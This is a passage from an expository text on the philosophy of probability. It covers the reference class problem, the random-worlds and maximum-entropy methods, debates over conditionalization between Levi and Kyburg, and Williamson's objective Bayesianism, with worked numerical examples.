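| Robert, if half of all residents own cars | 60% and 40% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Thorn grants that the general rate can matter, but he objects that Pollock's use of it leads to peculiar results when the population is the set of all objects. Hardly any objects are gun owners, so the general rate of gun ownership is tiny. If the general rate of some property is 1% and half of each of two groups have it, Pollock's rule gives a probability of 0.99 that a person in both groups has it.

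Pollock's own theory can resolve this. Both groups consist entirely of people, and most objects are not people, so among objects without guns, membership in one group makes membership in the other far more likely. The second independence assumption therefore fails, as it did for the grey multi-storey buildings, and we should use the rate among people instead. In general, a should come from the narrowest class that contains both groups and has a known rate. Fred's physician may find several candidates, such as adults, men and people of Fred's age. She would need the rates for smokers and for people with high cholesterol within the class she chose.

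## Averaging over possible worlds instead of choosing a class

Fred's physician had to choose a population before she could combine her figures for cholesterol and smoking. Bacchus and colleagues think such choices arise because people look for a single class that sums up everything relevant to a case. Their random-worlds method uses all the available information and never picks a class. It rests on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them.

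### Counting worlds

In this method, a world is a complete description of a population of N individuals. It specifies which individuals have each property and which individual each name refers to. To find the probability of a claim, we take these steps:

1. Write down everything we know.
2. List every world with N individuals that fits it.
3. Treat these worlds as equally likely.
4. Find the share of them in which the claim is true.
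5. See what value this share approaches as N grows, because we seldom know the size of the population but usually know that it is large.

As a small example, suppose Eric, the patient with jaundice, is one of five patients, and the only properties are jaundice and hepatitis. Each patient can have jaundice, hepatitis, both or neither, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Eric could be any of the five, so there are 5,120 possible worlds. We know that Eric has jaundice and that 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis. With five patients, this is possible only if all five have jaundice and exactly four have hepatitis. There are five ways to choose the patient without hepatitis and five ways to choose Eric, so 25 worlds remain. Eric has hepatitis in 20 of them, so his probability of hepatitis is 20/25 = 0.8.

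If we took the 80% as exact, the number of jaundiced patients would have to be a multiple of five, which nobody who quotes such a figure means. Bacchus and colleagues therefore allow each statistic to be off by a small tolerance, τ. Writing K for what we know and A for the claim, the probability is

P(A | K) = lim(τ → 0) lim(N → ∞) [number of worlds that fit A and K] / [number of worlds that fit K]

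The population has to grow before the tolerance shrinks, because if the tolerance shrank first, the 80% would become exact again. The tolerance also lets default rules be treated as statistics within some τ of 1, much as in Adams's logic.

### Why the answer for Eric is 0.8

The result also holds for more than five patients. We can sort the worlds that fit our information into groups, so that the worlds in each group differ only in which patient is Eric. Within a group, the same patients have jaundice in every world, and about 80% of them have hepatitis. Eric can be any of the jaundiced patients, so he has hepatitis in about 80% of the group's worlds. Since this is true of every group, it is true of all the worlds together.

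Bacchus and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Suppose all we know about an individual is that it belongs to a certain class, and our other information implies that the target property has a rate between α and β in that class. Then the individual's probability of having the property, if the limit exists, is between α and β. As long as the 80% is precise, figures for other classes don't change Eric's probability. It is still 0.8 if we also know that at most 5% of all patients have hepatitis, or that another patient, Tom, has it.

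Suppose that Eric is tall, and nobody has figures for tall patients with jaundice. We can no longer let Eric be any jaundiced patient, because some of them may be short. Instead, we keep Eric's identity and everyone's height fixed, and vary which jaundiced patients have hepatitis. Each reassignment keeps the share with hepatitis at 80% and produces another world that fits what we know. Eric has hepatitis in 80% of these worlds, so his height doesn't change the probability.

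If almost all jaundiced patients with a fever have hepatitis, and Eric has a fever, this reshuffling no longer works. It would produce worlds in which many of these patients do not have hepatitis, which contradicts our information. We can reshuffle only among the jaundiced patients with a fever, so Eric's probability of having hepatitis rises to 1. If a blood test instead shows that he does not have hepatitis, we discard every world in which he does, and the probability is 0.

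A second theorem covers both irrelevance and specificity. It requires a class that contains the individual and has a known rate for the target property. Every other class with a known rate must either contain this whole class or share no members with it, and the property may not appear in anything else we know. The individual's probability is then the rate in this class, whatever else we know about the individual. For example, suppose that 90% of penguins, 5% of birds, 30% of animals, 1% of sparrows and nearly all fish swim. The probability that Opus, a black penguin with a large nose, swims is then 0.9.

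By the same theorem, a red Xian has a 0.09 probability of a defective lock, which falls to 0.02 after the inspector's count. A blue Xian then gets the 0.098 that the count implies for the other colours, without any further rule. Penguins also inherit warm-bloodedness from birds, which avoids the drowning problem. Eric's gerrymandered class does no harm because its statistic is true in almost every world, so adding it excludes almost no worlds.

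These results are impressive for such a simple definition, but the reshuffling rests on the strong assumption that a world in which only tall patients have hepatitis should get the same weight as any single world in which hepatitis is unrelated to height. Worlds of the second kind are far more numerous, so they determine the answer. This is Pollock's counting argument applied to worlds instead of subsets, and it raises the same doubt about whether the cases we ask about are typical.

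### Finding the answer without listing the worlds

Even a modest population has too many possible worlds to list. Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, show how to avoid listing them when every property describes a single individual. This condition allows properties like jaundice but excludes "infected by", which relates two people.

With k properties, there are 2ᵏ possible kinds of individual. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the shares of the population that belong to each kind. The entropy of these shares is

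H = −(u₁ ln u₁ + u₂ ln u₂ + …)

which is larger when the shares are more even. The number of worlds with given shares grows roughly as e^(NH). In a population of 1,000, a property has about 5 × 10³⁵ times as many worlds in which 500 individuals have it as worlds in which 300 do. If all we know is that at most 30% have it, then in nearly all the remaining worlds the share is close to 30%, and any given individual has it with probability 0.3.

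To compute an answer, then, we find the shares with the highest entropy that fit what we know, and read the probability from them. Grove and colleagues do this for Eric, adding that all patients with hepatitis have jaundice and that a quarter of patients have blue eyes. The shares are:

| | Blue eyes | Other eye colours |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice and hepatitis | 12.5% | 37.4% |
| Jaundice only | 3.1% | 9.3% |
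| Neither | 9.4% | 28.3% |

About 62.3% of the patients have jaundice and 49.9% have both jaundice and hepatitis, so Eric's probability of hepatitis is again 0.8. His probability of having both hepatitis and blue eyes is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, because the shares with the highest entropy make eye colour independent of the disease.

The table also implies that 62% of all patients have jaundice, a figure that comes entirely from the counting, since nobody supplied one. This doesn't matter for Eric, because we know he has jaundice, but it would matter for a patient we knew nothing about.

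The method can also use statistics that a reference class would leave out. Bacchus and colleagues adapt an example from Scott Goodwin, in which 90% of birds chirp but only 20% of moody magpies do. Tweety is a magpie of unknown mood. Most rules for choosing a class would put the probability that she chirps at 0.9, since we don't know that she is moody. But she might be, so they think the probability should be lower. Maximizing the entropy gives a probability of about 0.83, and about 15% of magpies are then moody.

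### The choice of vocabulary

Suppose we know that about half of birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. Opus is now just some individual who may or may not be a bird. We could describe this situation with the words "bird" and "flies", or with "bird" and "flying bird":

| Vocabulary | Kinds of individual | Tweety flies | Opus is a bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "flies" | Flying bird, flightless bird, flying non-bird, flightless non-bird | 1/2 | 1/2 |
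| "Bird" and "flying bird" | Flying bird, flightless bird, non-bird | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In both cases, entropy is highest when every kind has an equal share. Two of the four kinds in the first vocabulary are birds, and two of the three in the second. So the probability that Opus is a bird rises from 1/2 to 2/3 merely because we have stopped distinguishing non-birds that fly from those that don't.

Rewording a statement in a logically equivalent way doesn't change its probability, and neither does adding an unrelated word, which multiplies both counts by the same number. But redrawing the basic kinds can change it. In another of Bacchus and colleagues' examples, 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black. The probability that an arbitrary animal called Clyde is black is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47, because the method gives a non-bird an even chance of being black. As with the default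 share of red Xians, a finer division of colours changes the answer, which would be 0.32 if the colours were black, white and brown.

Bacchus and colleagues admit that the method is too sensitive to such changes, and they consider three responses. The first is to look for a method without this weakness, perhaps one that gives ranges instead of single numbers. But Halpern and Koller proved in 1995 that essentially no interesting method that goes beyond deduction can be independent of vocabulary in their sense. The second is to accept the dependence because a choice of words expresses some of what we know or suspect, much as machine learning researchers accept that nobody can learn from data without some initial bias. The third is to identify the questions whose answers don't depend on the vocabulary. Tweety's probability of flying is the same in both rows of the table, while Opus's probability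 of being a bird changes because nothing we know bears on it.

The last response seems the most useful, since a doctor would want to know which of her probabilities came from patient records and which from her choice of words. The second response is harder to apply. Bacchus and colleagues wanted guidelines for choosing a good vocabulary but did not have any. They also found that the method gives odd predictions about causes and effects if we describe events over time in the most obvious way. In 1994 they proposed a different description that removes these oddities, but somebody has to notice them first.

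### Ten birds and the eleventh

Suppose we observe ten birds, nine of which fly, and want the probability that the eleventh flies. For every world in which it flies, there is another that is identical except that it doesn't. Both worlds fit the ten observations, so the probability is one half, and it would still be one half after a million observations.

Knowing the overall rate doesn't help. If 9% of Xians have defective locks, and a mechanic finds defects in 15 of 30 red Xians, the random-worlds probability for the next red Xian is still 0.09 in a very large fleet. To get a different answer, the owner would need a figure for red Xians as a class. But as Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge, such figures nearly always come from samples. Nobody has examined every jaundiced patient to arrive at the 80%. The method therefore starts from statistics it could not itself have justified. Bacchus and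 colleagues note that Carnap seems to have lost his enthusiasm for a similar method for this reason.

They hoped that a better description of the situation would solve the problem, such as one where individuals share causes like genes. From seeing a tall giraffe, we would then learn a lot about other giraffes and less about other animals. They also suggested writing down how much we trust a sample, as in "with probability at least 0.9, about 20% of animals are tall". This statement is not true or false in any one world, so it requires an extended method, which the same four researchers developed in *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (2013), first published in 1994. The method lets us use what we have learned from a sample, but we still have to decide by other means what the sample shows.

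A more promising variant, random propensities, does learn. It assumes that birds have some unknown propensity to fly and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. If nine of ten observed birds fly, the probability that the next one flies is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. Koller and Halpern found in 1996 that this variant keeps many of the attractive results about specificity and irrelevance, so those results do not require all worlds to be equally likely. But the variant learns too readily. If we know that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall, because it treats the giraffes as a fair sample of everything. To prevent this, we would need to specify which individuals are a guide to which others.

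### Questions with no answer

Sometimes the share of worlds does not converge to a single value. Grove and colleagues give an example in which either at most 30% of individuals have a property or at least 70% do. Shares of 30% and 70% have the same entropy, so a tiny difference between the two tolerances determines which kind of world is more common. Depending on how the tolerances shrink, the probability that an individual has the property approaches 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, so the method gives no answer.

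Bacchus and colleagues reply that a missing limit often indicates missing information, as with the conflicting rules about Quakers and Republicans. Grove and colleagues add that one could report a range instead, and that they expect such cases to be rare in practice. These replies are reasonable, but the method looks worse if we change the example slightly. If the share is either at most 30% or at least 60%, the limit exists and the probability is 0.6. Because 60% is closer to one half than 30% is, vastly more worlds have that share, and the method makes us practically certain that the 30% alternative is false. Someone who had heard only that one of the two was true would have no good reason for such confidence.

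Computation is another obstacle. Even with only one-place properties, 300 of them again require Pollock's impossible 2³⁰⁰ numbers unless we find a shortcut. Once the vocabulary includes a relation between two individuals, such as "infected by", Grove and colleagues believe that maximum entropy no longer helps. They had also shown that no general procedure can decide whether the limit exists.

Bacchus and colleagues answer that the proofs of difficulty use artificial sets of facts that imitate a running computer. Most practical statistics concern one-place properties, and fast approximate methods for maximizing entropy often work well. Their theorems also give many answers without counting. A doctor can use the 80% once she has checked which class satisfies the conditions of the second theorem.

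### Does the reference class belong to the problem?

Bacchus and colleagues conclude that the reference class is only part of "one proposed solution strategy". The problem is to get from what we know to a probability for Eric, which can be described without mentioning a class. They are right, since their definition never refers to a class but still yields the 80% for Eric, gives narrower statistics priority, and produces a number for Tweety when no single class contains all the relevant information. Reichenbach's rule then looks like a shortcut that works in simple cases.

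The random-worlds method doesn't fully remove the difficulty behind the rule. Venn's problem was that John Smith resembles other people in countless ways, and someone has to decide which resemblances count. In the random-worlds method, the choice of vocabulary partly determines which ones do. Suppose we replace "moody" with "sulky" and "irritable", and say that every moody bird is exactly one of these. The statistics and our knowledge of Tweety stay the same, but there are now two kinds of moody magpie instead of one. Moody magpies therefore make up a larger share of all magpies, and the probability that Tweety chirps falls from 0.83 to 0.78.

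## Whether withdrawing a default agrees with Bayesian updating

Counting worlds is one form of conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for updating a distribution. If E is everything we have just learned, then

new P(H) = old P(H | E)

In Bayesian updating, the new probability is one of the old conditional probabilities. Kyburg's evidential probability has no such link between old and new. Whenever our knowledge changes, we use all of it to list the classes with known frequencies and apply his principles again, ignoring the probability we had before.

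Withdrawing a default and Bayesian updating often agree. The Xian owner's figures of 0.09, 0.26 and 0.30 are both her old conditional probabilities and the frequencies in the narrowest class she knows about at each stage. The procedures can disagree when the statistics for the narrower class are vague, because Kyburg then uses the figure for the wider class.

### Levi's urns

Isaac Levi and Kyburg had a long dispute about such cases. Levi's *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002) gives an example. Urn C contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D contains 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and we have no idea how they chose which one. The draw wins if it is a black ball from C or a white ball from D. In either urn 90% of the balls win, so the probability of winning is 0.9.

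Smith now sees that the ball is black, so the draw wins only if the urn is C. Among draws of black balls, the share that win could be anything from 0 to 1, because it depends on how often people choose C. This range doesn't conflict with 0.9, so Kyburg's strength rule keeps the 0.9. Smith's probability that the urn was C was the whole range from 0 to 1 before the draw, and after one black ball it is exactly 0.9.

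Someone who conditionalizes needs a prior probability p that the urn is C, and after a black ball gets

P(C | black) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Probability of urn C before the draw | After a black ball, by conditionalization |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Kyburg therefore gives the answer that follows from a prior of one half, although his theory does not supply that prior. Levi accuses him of reaching a conclusion without the assumption needed to support it.

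Levi's own principle, confirmational conditionalization, applies to a person with a fixed rule for turning any body of knowledge into probabilities. The probabilities for a larger body of knowledge must equal those for a smaller one, conditional on what the larger one adds. Levi allows a person to hold a set of distributions instead of a single precise prior and to update each of them, which leaves Smith with a range from 0 to 1. People may also change the rule, but to avoid begging the question they must first adopt a set that includes both the old distribution and its rivals.

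Another of his examples seems harder for Kyburg to defend. If a fair coin lands heads, someone draws from urn A, where 90 of the 100 balls are red. If it lands tails, they draw from urn B, where either 80 or 90 of the 100 are red. Before the toss, the probability of red is between 0.85 and 0.90. Jones then learns the coin landed tails. The range for urn B is 0.80 to 0.90, which contains the earlier range, so Kyburg still uses 0.85 to 0.90. But the lower limit of 0.85 comes from averaging in urn A, and Jones knows nobody drew from it.

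### Kyburg's reply

According to Williamson, Kyburg answered Levi in 1977 by rejecting conditionalization as a general rule, not by denying the conflict. The urn example gives him some support. Someone who guesses C after every black ball and D after every white one will be right 90% of the time, however often people choose each urn. But this is an average over both colours, and Smith knows that his ball is black. If people choose D 99% of the time, only about 8% of black balls come from C.

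The best-known example in the dispute is a Swede called Petersen. Kyburg, in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, supposes that 90% of Swedes are Protestants. Suppose also that Petersen lives in a town where the rate is either 85% or 95% (an invented detail). The strength rule gives a probability of 0.9 that he is a Protestant. A Bayesian who follows the town's rate once she knows it gets 0.9 only if she gives each of the two rates a probability of one half. If the possible rates are 70% and 95%, Kyburg's answer is still 0.9, but the Bayesian must give the higher rate a probability of 0.8 to match it. Kyburg's answer therefore acts like a prior chosen to make the expected rate 90%, whichever rates are possible.

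The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld also argued that Kyburg's system conflicts with conditionalization, in a 2007 paper that Williamson cites alongside Levi's objection. Whether this conflict refutes Kyburg depends on whether conditionalization is compulsory. *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* argues that Levi's objection is not enough to refute Kyburg, and that the Petersen case instead reveals defects in other parts of both Kyburg's and Levi's systems.

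### Bets that always lose

The usual argument that conditionalization is compulsory concerns a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Paul Teller published a version in 1973. Suppose the owner gives a probability of 0.33 that her Xian came from the bad plant, and a probability of 0.26 that the lock is defective if it did. She also plans to use 0.20, not 0.26, if the papers show that it came from there. A bookmaker who knows this sells her three bets at prices that she considers fair:

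| The bet pays if | Payment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The car is from the plant and has a defective lock | $100 | $8.58 |
| The car is not from the plant | $26 | $17.42 |
| The car is from the plant | $6 | $1.98 |

She pays $27.98. If the car is not from the plant, she collects $26. If it is, she collects $6 and sells the first bet back for $20, which is what she now thinks it is worth. Either way she loses $1.98.

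Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, reply that she can refuse the bets. Anyone capable of deduction can see that the whole package loses, whatever her degrees of belief. The argument works only if something forces her to name prices and accept every bet at those prices. A sensible person might also want compensation for having her money tied up, and so pay less than $1 in total for a $1 bet on rain and a $1 bet against it. Her prices don't have to match her beliefs either. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.4 can offer even odds on both heads and tails, and no bookmaker can guarantee her a loss.

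They also have two replies about the change over time. If the owner already knows she will use 0.20, she can price the first bet at $6.60 today, which leaves the bookmaker no profit. If she does not know how she will respond to the evidence, she has no plan for the bookmaker to exploit.

But pricing the bet at $6.60 makes her present conditional probability 0.20, so she is conditionalizing when she later moves to 0.20. The reply about having no plan is better, but it is of limited use to Kyburg because anyone can work out the results of his rules in advance. A better defense is that he often gives a range, and someone with a range need not name a single price at which she would both buy and sell.

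### Changing one's mind about the evidence

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos also describe people who seem reasonable but do not conditionalize. One of them knows that a man is either Swedish or Norwegian and gives a probability of 0.2 to his being Swedish. She also gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. She gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim being true and the man being Swedish, and 0.1 to the claim being true and the man being Norwegian. If she then learns that the claim is true, conditionalization gives a probability of 0.5 that he is Swedish. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos think she may reasonably consider him more likely to be Swedish than Norwegian.

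A Bayesian can answer that she chose the wrong prior. If she had split the 0.2 into 0.16 and 0.04, she would still have given him a 0.2 probability of being Swedish, and conditionalization would have taken her to 0.8. They suggest that she may have had other evidence for the equal split. But other evidence about this man might be a good reason not to apply the 80% to him.

Their story of a footrace is more persuasive. A man expects two equally fit runners to tie, and gives each the same tiny probability of winning outright. He knows that one of them badly needs to win, but he thinks motivation makes little difference. When he learns only that somebody won, he decides that he underrated motivation and favours the runner who needs to win. Conditionalization would keep the two runners' probabilities equal. A Bayesian could say that he should have allowed for this possibility beforehand, but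 that would take a great deal of foresight. In Levi's terms, the man has changed his rule for weighing evidence, and Levi allows that.

Another example is a rule that Carnap considered in 1952. Like partial pooling, it counts the starting estimate as λ extra observations, where λ is the square root of the sample size. Suppose the starting estimate is 1/4 and two of four objects have the property. Then λ is 2. If we suppose that a fifth object has the property, the probability that a sixth has it is 3.5/7, or 0.500. If we observe that the fifth object has it, λ rises to √5 and the probability is 0.492. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos call such a method flexible. The difference is small, but it is hard to see why the starting estimate should gain weight only when we make the observation.

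### Why certainty is permanent

Conditionalizing on E gives E a probability of 1. Suppose we later learn F, which has some positive probability. Since E is certain, P(E and F) equals P(F), and so

P(E | F) = P(E and F) / P(F) = 1

Once the owner conditionalizes on E, "the lock is broken", no later evidence can lower its probability. The mechanic's phone call about the wrong car therefore cannot bring her back to 0.30, although it could when she was able to respond by withdrawing the report.

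She could instead conditionalize on "the mechanic said that the lock is broken", which remains true after the phone call. Her prior would then have to cover the possibility that a mechanic examines the wrong car, which takes some of the enormous work of specifying a complete prior. Levi treats giving up a certainty as a separate kind of change, after which a person applies the same rule to what she still knows.

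Some Bayesians, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in allowing evidence that is less than certain. Under his rule, if experience changes the probability of E to q, then

new P(H) = q × old P(H | E) + (1 − q) × old P(H | not E)

Suppose the papers in the glove box are smudged, and the owner becomes 80% sure that her car came from the bad plant. The probability of a defective lock is then 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.21. If she sees the papers in better light and becomes only 10% sure, that probability falls to about 0.035. She can reverse the update because she was never certain. But the rule does not determine the 80%, and it does not let someone who has already given E a probability of 1 reverse the update, since she has no probability of H given that E is false.

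Forgetting is a further difficulty. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, under which my probability for a claim now should be r if I suppose that my future probability for it will be r. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos take a counterexample from W. J. Talbott. A man who eats spaghetti on one evening in ten is 99% sure that he ate it tonight. In a year he will have forgotten and will put the probability at 10%, but that gives him no reason to lower it now. Van Fraassen also appealed to calibration. A calibrated forecaster is one for whom, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when she gives rain a 70% probability. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos cite work by Seidenfeld showing that this notion is inadequate.

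### How the evidence came to be true

Conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule both leave probabilities conditional on E unchanged. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that we should sometimes change these too. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and we learn that Al's coin or Betty's (or both) landed heads. Conditionalization gives a probability of 1/3 that both landed heads. Since Cleo's coin is independent of the others, the probability of three heads is 1/6.

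These numbers are right if a sign tells us only that the two coins were not both tails. But suppose we see one of the two coins land heads without knowing whose it is, while a curtain hides the other. The hidden coin still has an even chance of heads, so the probability that both landed heads is 1/2, and the probability of three heads is 1/4. If we look twice and see heads each time, perhaps on the same coin, the probabilities can be higher still:

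| How we learn that at least one of the two coins landed heads | Both landed heads | All three landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| A sign rules out two tails | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| We see one unidentified coin land heads | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| We see heads twice, with an even chance that we saw both coins | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, generalizes Jeffrey's rule. In active conditioning, the experience changes both the probability that E is true and how likely it is that Al's coin, Betty's coin or both made E true.

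The obvious objection is that we learned more than E. If we conditionalize on "the coin on the left landed heads", we get 1/2 without any new rule. Yablo accepts that nothing is definitively wrong with adding such a description, but doubts that people can always state what they noticed in enough detail to use it. This practical doubt is reasonable, but the example itself counts only against people who conditionalize on part of their evidence. As in the case of the salesman who tested locks before choosing the owner's car, the way the information reached us matters as well as the information.

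### David's alibi

Psychologists have found that people do not always conditionalize, even when they learn only that one option is ruled out. *Category-based updating* (Zhao and Osherson, 2013) introduces the problem with a murder. Miss Marple saw the crime from far away and thinks the killer was a man. She gives four male suspects probabilities of 0.17, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.18, which total 0.70, and four female suspects 0.07, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.08. Then David, one of the men with a probability of 0.18, turns out to have a solid alibi.

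Conditionalization divides each remaining probability by 0.82. The men's total falls to 0.52/0.82, or about 0.63, and the women's rises to 0.37. Miss Marple reasons that the alibi has nothing to do with her impression of a man, so she keeps the men's total at 0.70 and shares David's probability among the other three men. Albert's probability becomes 0.229, compared with 0.207 under conditionalization.

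Zhao and Osherson tested this with undergraduates at Princeton. In the first experiment, 41 students watched 100 shapes flash past on a screen, too fast to count, and estimated the probability that each of eight shapes would be the next one drawn. They then learned that one shape had not been drawn, and gave new estimates. The eight shapes could be divided into two groups of four, for example by colour or form. In the second experiment, 30 students relied on general knowledge for questions such as which of eight cities had the largest population. Zhao and Osherson kept only the trials in which a student had rated every member of one group above every member of the other.

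| Experiment | Group of the excluded option | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More probable | 131 | 91 closer to keeping the group's total |
| 1 | Less probable | 124 | 78 closer to conditionalization |
| 2 | More probable | 90 | 64 closer to keeping the group's total |
| 2 | Less probable | 60 | 42 closer to conditionalization |

When the excluded option came from the more probable group, keeping that group's total unchanged predicted the students' answers better on average than conditionalization did in both experiments, and the difference was statistically reliable. Conditionalization's advantage for the less probable group was not statistically reliable. In the first experiment, students left the more probable group's total exactly unchanged in 57 of the 131 trials. Many other answers were probably a compromise between the two methods.

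Miss Marple's reasoning is usually wrong, though appealing. If all eight suspects were about equally likely before she considered what she saw, her impression makes each man a little over twice as likely as each woman. The alibi doesn't change that ratio for the remaining suspects, but it leaves only three men, so the men's total probability has to fall. It would stay at about 0.70 if the police had decided beforehand to clear one innocent man, whoever the killer was. Students who wondered how the experimenters chose which shape to exclude could have had a similar reason for keeping the total, though the results don't show that they did.

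### Writing the default into the prior

A Bayesian who accepts conditionalization can still use defaults by building them into the prior. The philosopher David Lewis did this for chances in 1980 with his Principal Principle:

P(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

for any E that is "admissible". Similarly, the owner can give her lock a 0.09 probability of being defective, conditional on its being in a Xian, on the 9% rate and on any admissible evidence. The mechanic's report is inadmissible, so she is free to give a different probability conditional on that. Lewis counted facts about the past and present as admissible. With frequencies we have to be stricter, since the papers in the glove box concern the past and still change the owner's probability.

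Lewis left open what else is admissible. Philosophers mostly expected inadmissible evidence to be limited to rare cases, such as a message from someone who can see the future. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) describes a surprising result by Christian Wallmann and James Hawthorne. Maria is about to roll two fair dice and assigns a probability of 1/6 to a total of seven. John says that he will buy her dinner if and only if she rolls a seven. Wallmann and Hawthorne conclude that this ordinary remark is a defeater.

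To see why, suppose Maria had already given dinner a probability d, independent of the dice. Conditionalizing on "seven if and only if dinner" leaves two possibilities, both or neither, and gives

P(seven) = (1/6)d / [(1/6)d + (5/6)(1 − d)]

The probability of a seven rises to 0.64 if d is 0.9 and falls to 0.02 if d is 0.1. It stays at 1/6 only if d is 0.5.

Nobody should expect a promise of dinner to affect the dice. A Bayesian can reply that Maria learned not only the "if and only if" but also that John promised it. If he was equally likely to make the promise whatever the dice were going to do, the promise is no evidence about them, so the probability of a seven stays at 1/6 and the probability of dinner moves to 1/6. This answers the example, but it also means that we cannot tell from a statement's content alone whether it is admissible.

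The 2020 paper considers whether the trouble comes from using ordinary probability theory, which does not mark any event as being about a probability. Its count of possible events suggests that defeaters should be common in that theory. For example, if three of ten cars have defective locks, the full set of ten is the only one of the 1,024 possible selections with a rate of exactly 30%. This is consistent with Pollock's argument that nearly all subclasses match their parent class, because he requires only a close match in very large classes.

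*Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* then considers the logician Haim Gaifman's higher-order probability spaces, where "the expert's probability of rain is 0.3" is itself an event with a probability. Wallmann and Hawthorne's result still holds there, and the paper doubts whether any theory can model direct inference by conditional probability. That doubt seems too pessimistic about Maria's dice, but the result does show that more careful notation would not solve the problem.

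### Conditionalizing on part of the evidence

Thorn's *Defeasible Conditionalization* tries to combine the two procedures. Standard conditionalization requires a prior probability conditional on everything a person knows, and she seldom has one. *Defeasible Conditionalization* lets her use a probability conditional on part of her evidence, unless something defeats it:

1. If her prior gives P(A | B) = r and she knows B, she has a default reason to set her new probability for A to r.
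2. This reason fails if she also knows a more specific statement B′ that implies B, and her prior for A given B′ conflicts with r.

Suppose the owner's prior gives a probability of 0.09 for a Xian and 0.26 for a Xian from the bad plant. She knows that her car came from the plant, has a scratched door and once belonged to a dentist. She has no prior probability conditional on all of this, so she uses 0.26. If she had one, the method would agree with standard conditionalization.

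She also starts from her initial prior every time, so she can drop a piece of evidence and recalculate the probability from the rest. With this method, however, updating in one step may give a different result from updating in several.

Rule 2 does not help with overlapping classes. If the prior gives 0.1 conditional on B and 0.9 conditional on C, and she knows both B and C, neither statement is more specific, so Thorn needs further rules. Rule 2 also does not answer Levi by itself. The range from 0 to 1 for black balls does not conflict with 0.9, so the rule leaves the 0.9 in place, as Kyburg does. Thorn has extended conditionalization to people with gaps in their priors, but a default still fills the gaps.

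### A new distribution for each body of evidence

Williamson thinks that the narrowest-class rule and standard Bayesianism cannot both be right. In his example, 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, as do 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. A man called Cheesewright is 21. Someone who knows both rates would naturally give him these probabilities of a cough:

| What else we know about Cheesewright | Probability of a cough |
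|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 |
| He has tuberculosis | 0.97 |
| He does not have tuberculosis | 0.17 |

If these are conditional probabilities from a single prior, and s is the probability that he has tuberculosis, then

0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s)

This is true only if s is 0, but we did not assume that he could not have tuberculosis.

The natural Bayesian answer is to lower the last figure. If people with tuberculosis cough more than average, everyone else must cough less, just as a low rate of defective locks among red Xians raised the estimate for blue ones. Williamson replies that this would let a "mischief maker" undermine any use of the rule. The mischief maker would only have to tell us, truthfully, that some factors make coughs more common and that Cheesewright doesn't have them all. We would then have to put Cheesewright's probability of a cough below 0.17, although we don't know what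 the factors are or how much they matter.

This objection seems weaker than the inconsistency. Everyone lacks some risk factors and has others, so we learn little from the message. It should noticeably change our estimate only if the mischief maker had looked for factors that Cheesewright lacks and kept quiet about those he has.

Williamson's other objection concerns chances. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and on weak evidence we give a 0.3 probability that a certain patient's cancer will return. We then learn that either both will happen or neither will. Conditionalization gives each a probability of one half, whether or not the two are independent, because "both" and "neither" were equally probable beforehand. Williamson thinks we should be allowed to go above one half, since we have much better evidence about the rain. The objection is fair if the 0.3 was little more than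 a guess, since a single number does not record how much evidence supports it. It has less force against Levi, who could represent a poorly supported probability by a range.

Wallmann and Williamson (2020) trace these conflicts to a key commitment of standard subjective Bayesianism, that our degrees of belief on supposing E must be conditional probabilities from one fixed function. Williamson gives up this assumption. For each body of evidence, he chooses a new distribution that fits the known chances or frequencies and is otherwise as even as possible, as in the maximum entropy rule. The three numbers for Cheesewright then belong to three different distributions, so they cannot contradict each other. A person can also move away from a probability of 0 or 1 when unexpected evidence arrives.

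Williamson still calls this view Bayesian, because the probabilities are rational degrees of belief and often match the results of conditionalization. But he sides with Kyburg on the central issue, since he works out each probability from all the present evidence. He would presumably also give Smith 0.9 after the black ball, because he ignores any class whose frequency could be anything from 0 to 1.

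Separate distributions remove the contradiction, but they do not make all three numbers correct. If any 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, the rate of coughs among the others must be below 17%. Someone who still uses 0.17 for Cheesewright after learning that he is healthy ignores this, and Williamson leaves open whether doing so is reasonable. Bacchus and colleagues' random-worlds method, which uses a single prior, lowers the figure automatically.

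## Whether a single case has one right class

Williamson gives Cheesewright three probabilities of a cough, one for each body of evidence, and none of them is the probability that he will cough independent of evidence. Many people feel that such a probability must exist and that statistics only help us find it. If so, the right class for Cheesewright, among the many he belongs to, is the one whose frequency equals that probability.

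Philosophers have often treated the difficulty of naming this class as a fatal objection to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of every other major theory of probability face the same difficulty.

### Propensities and degrees of belief

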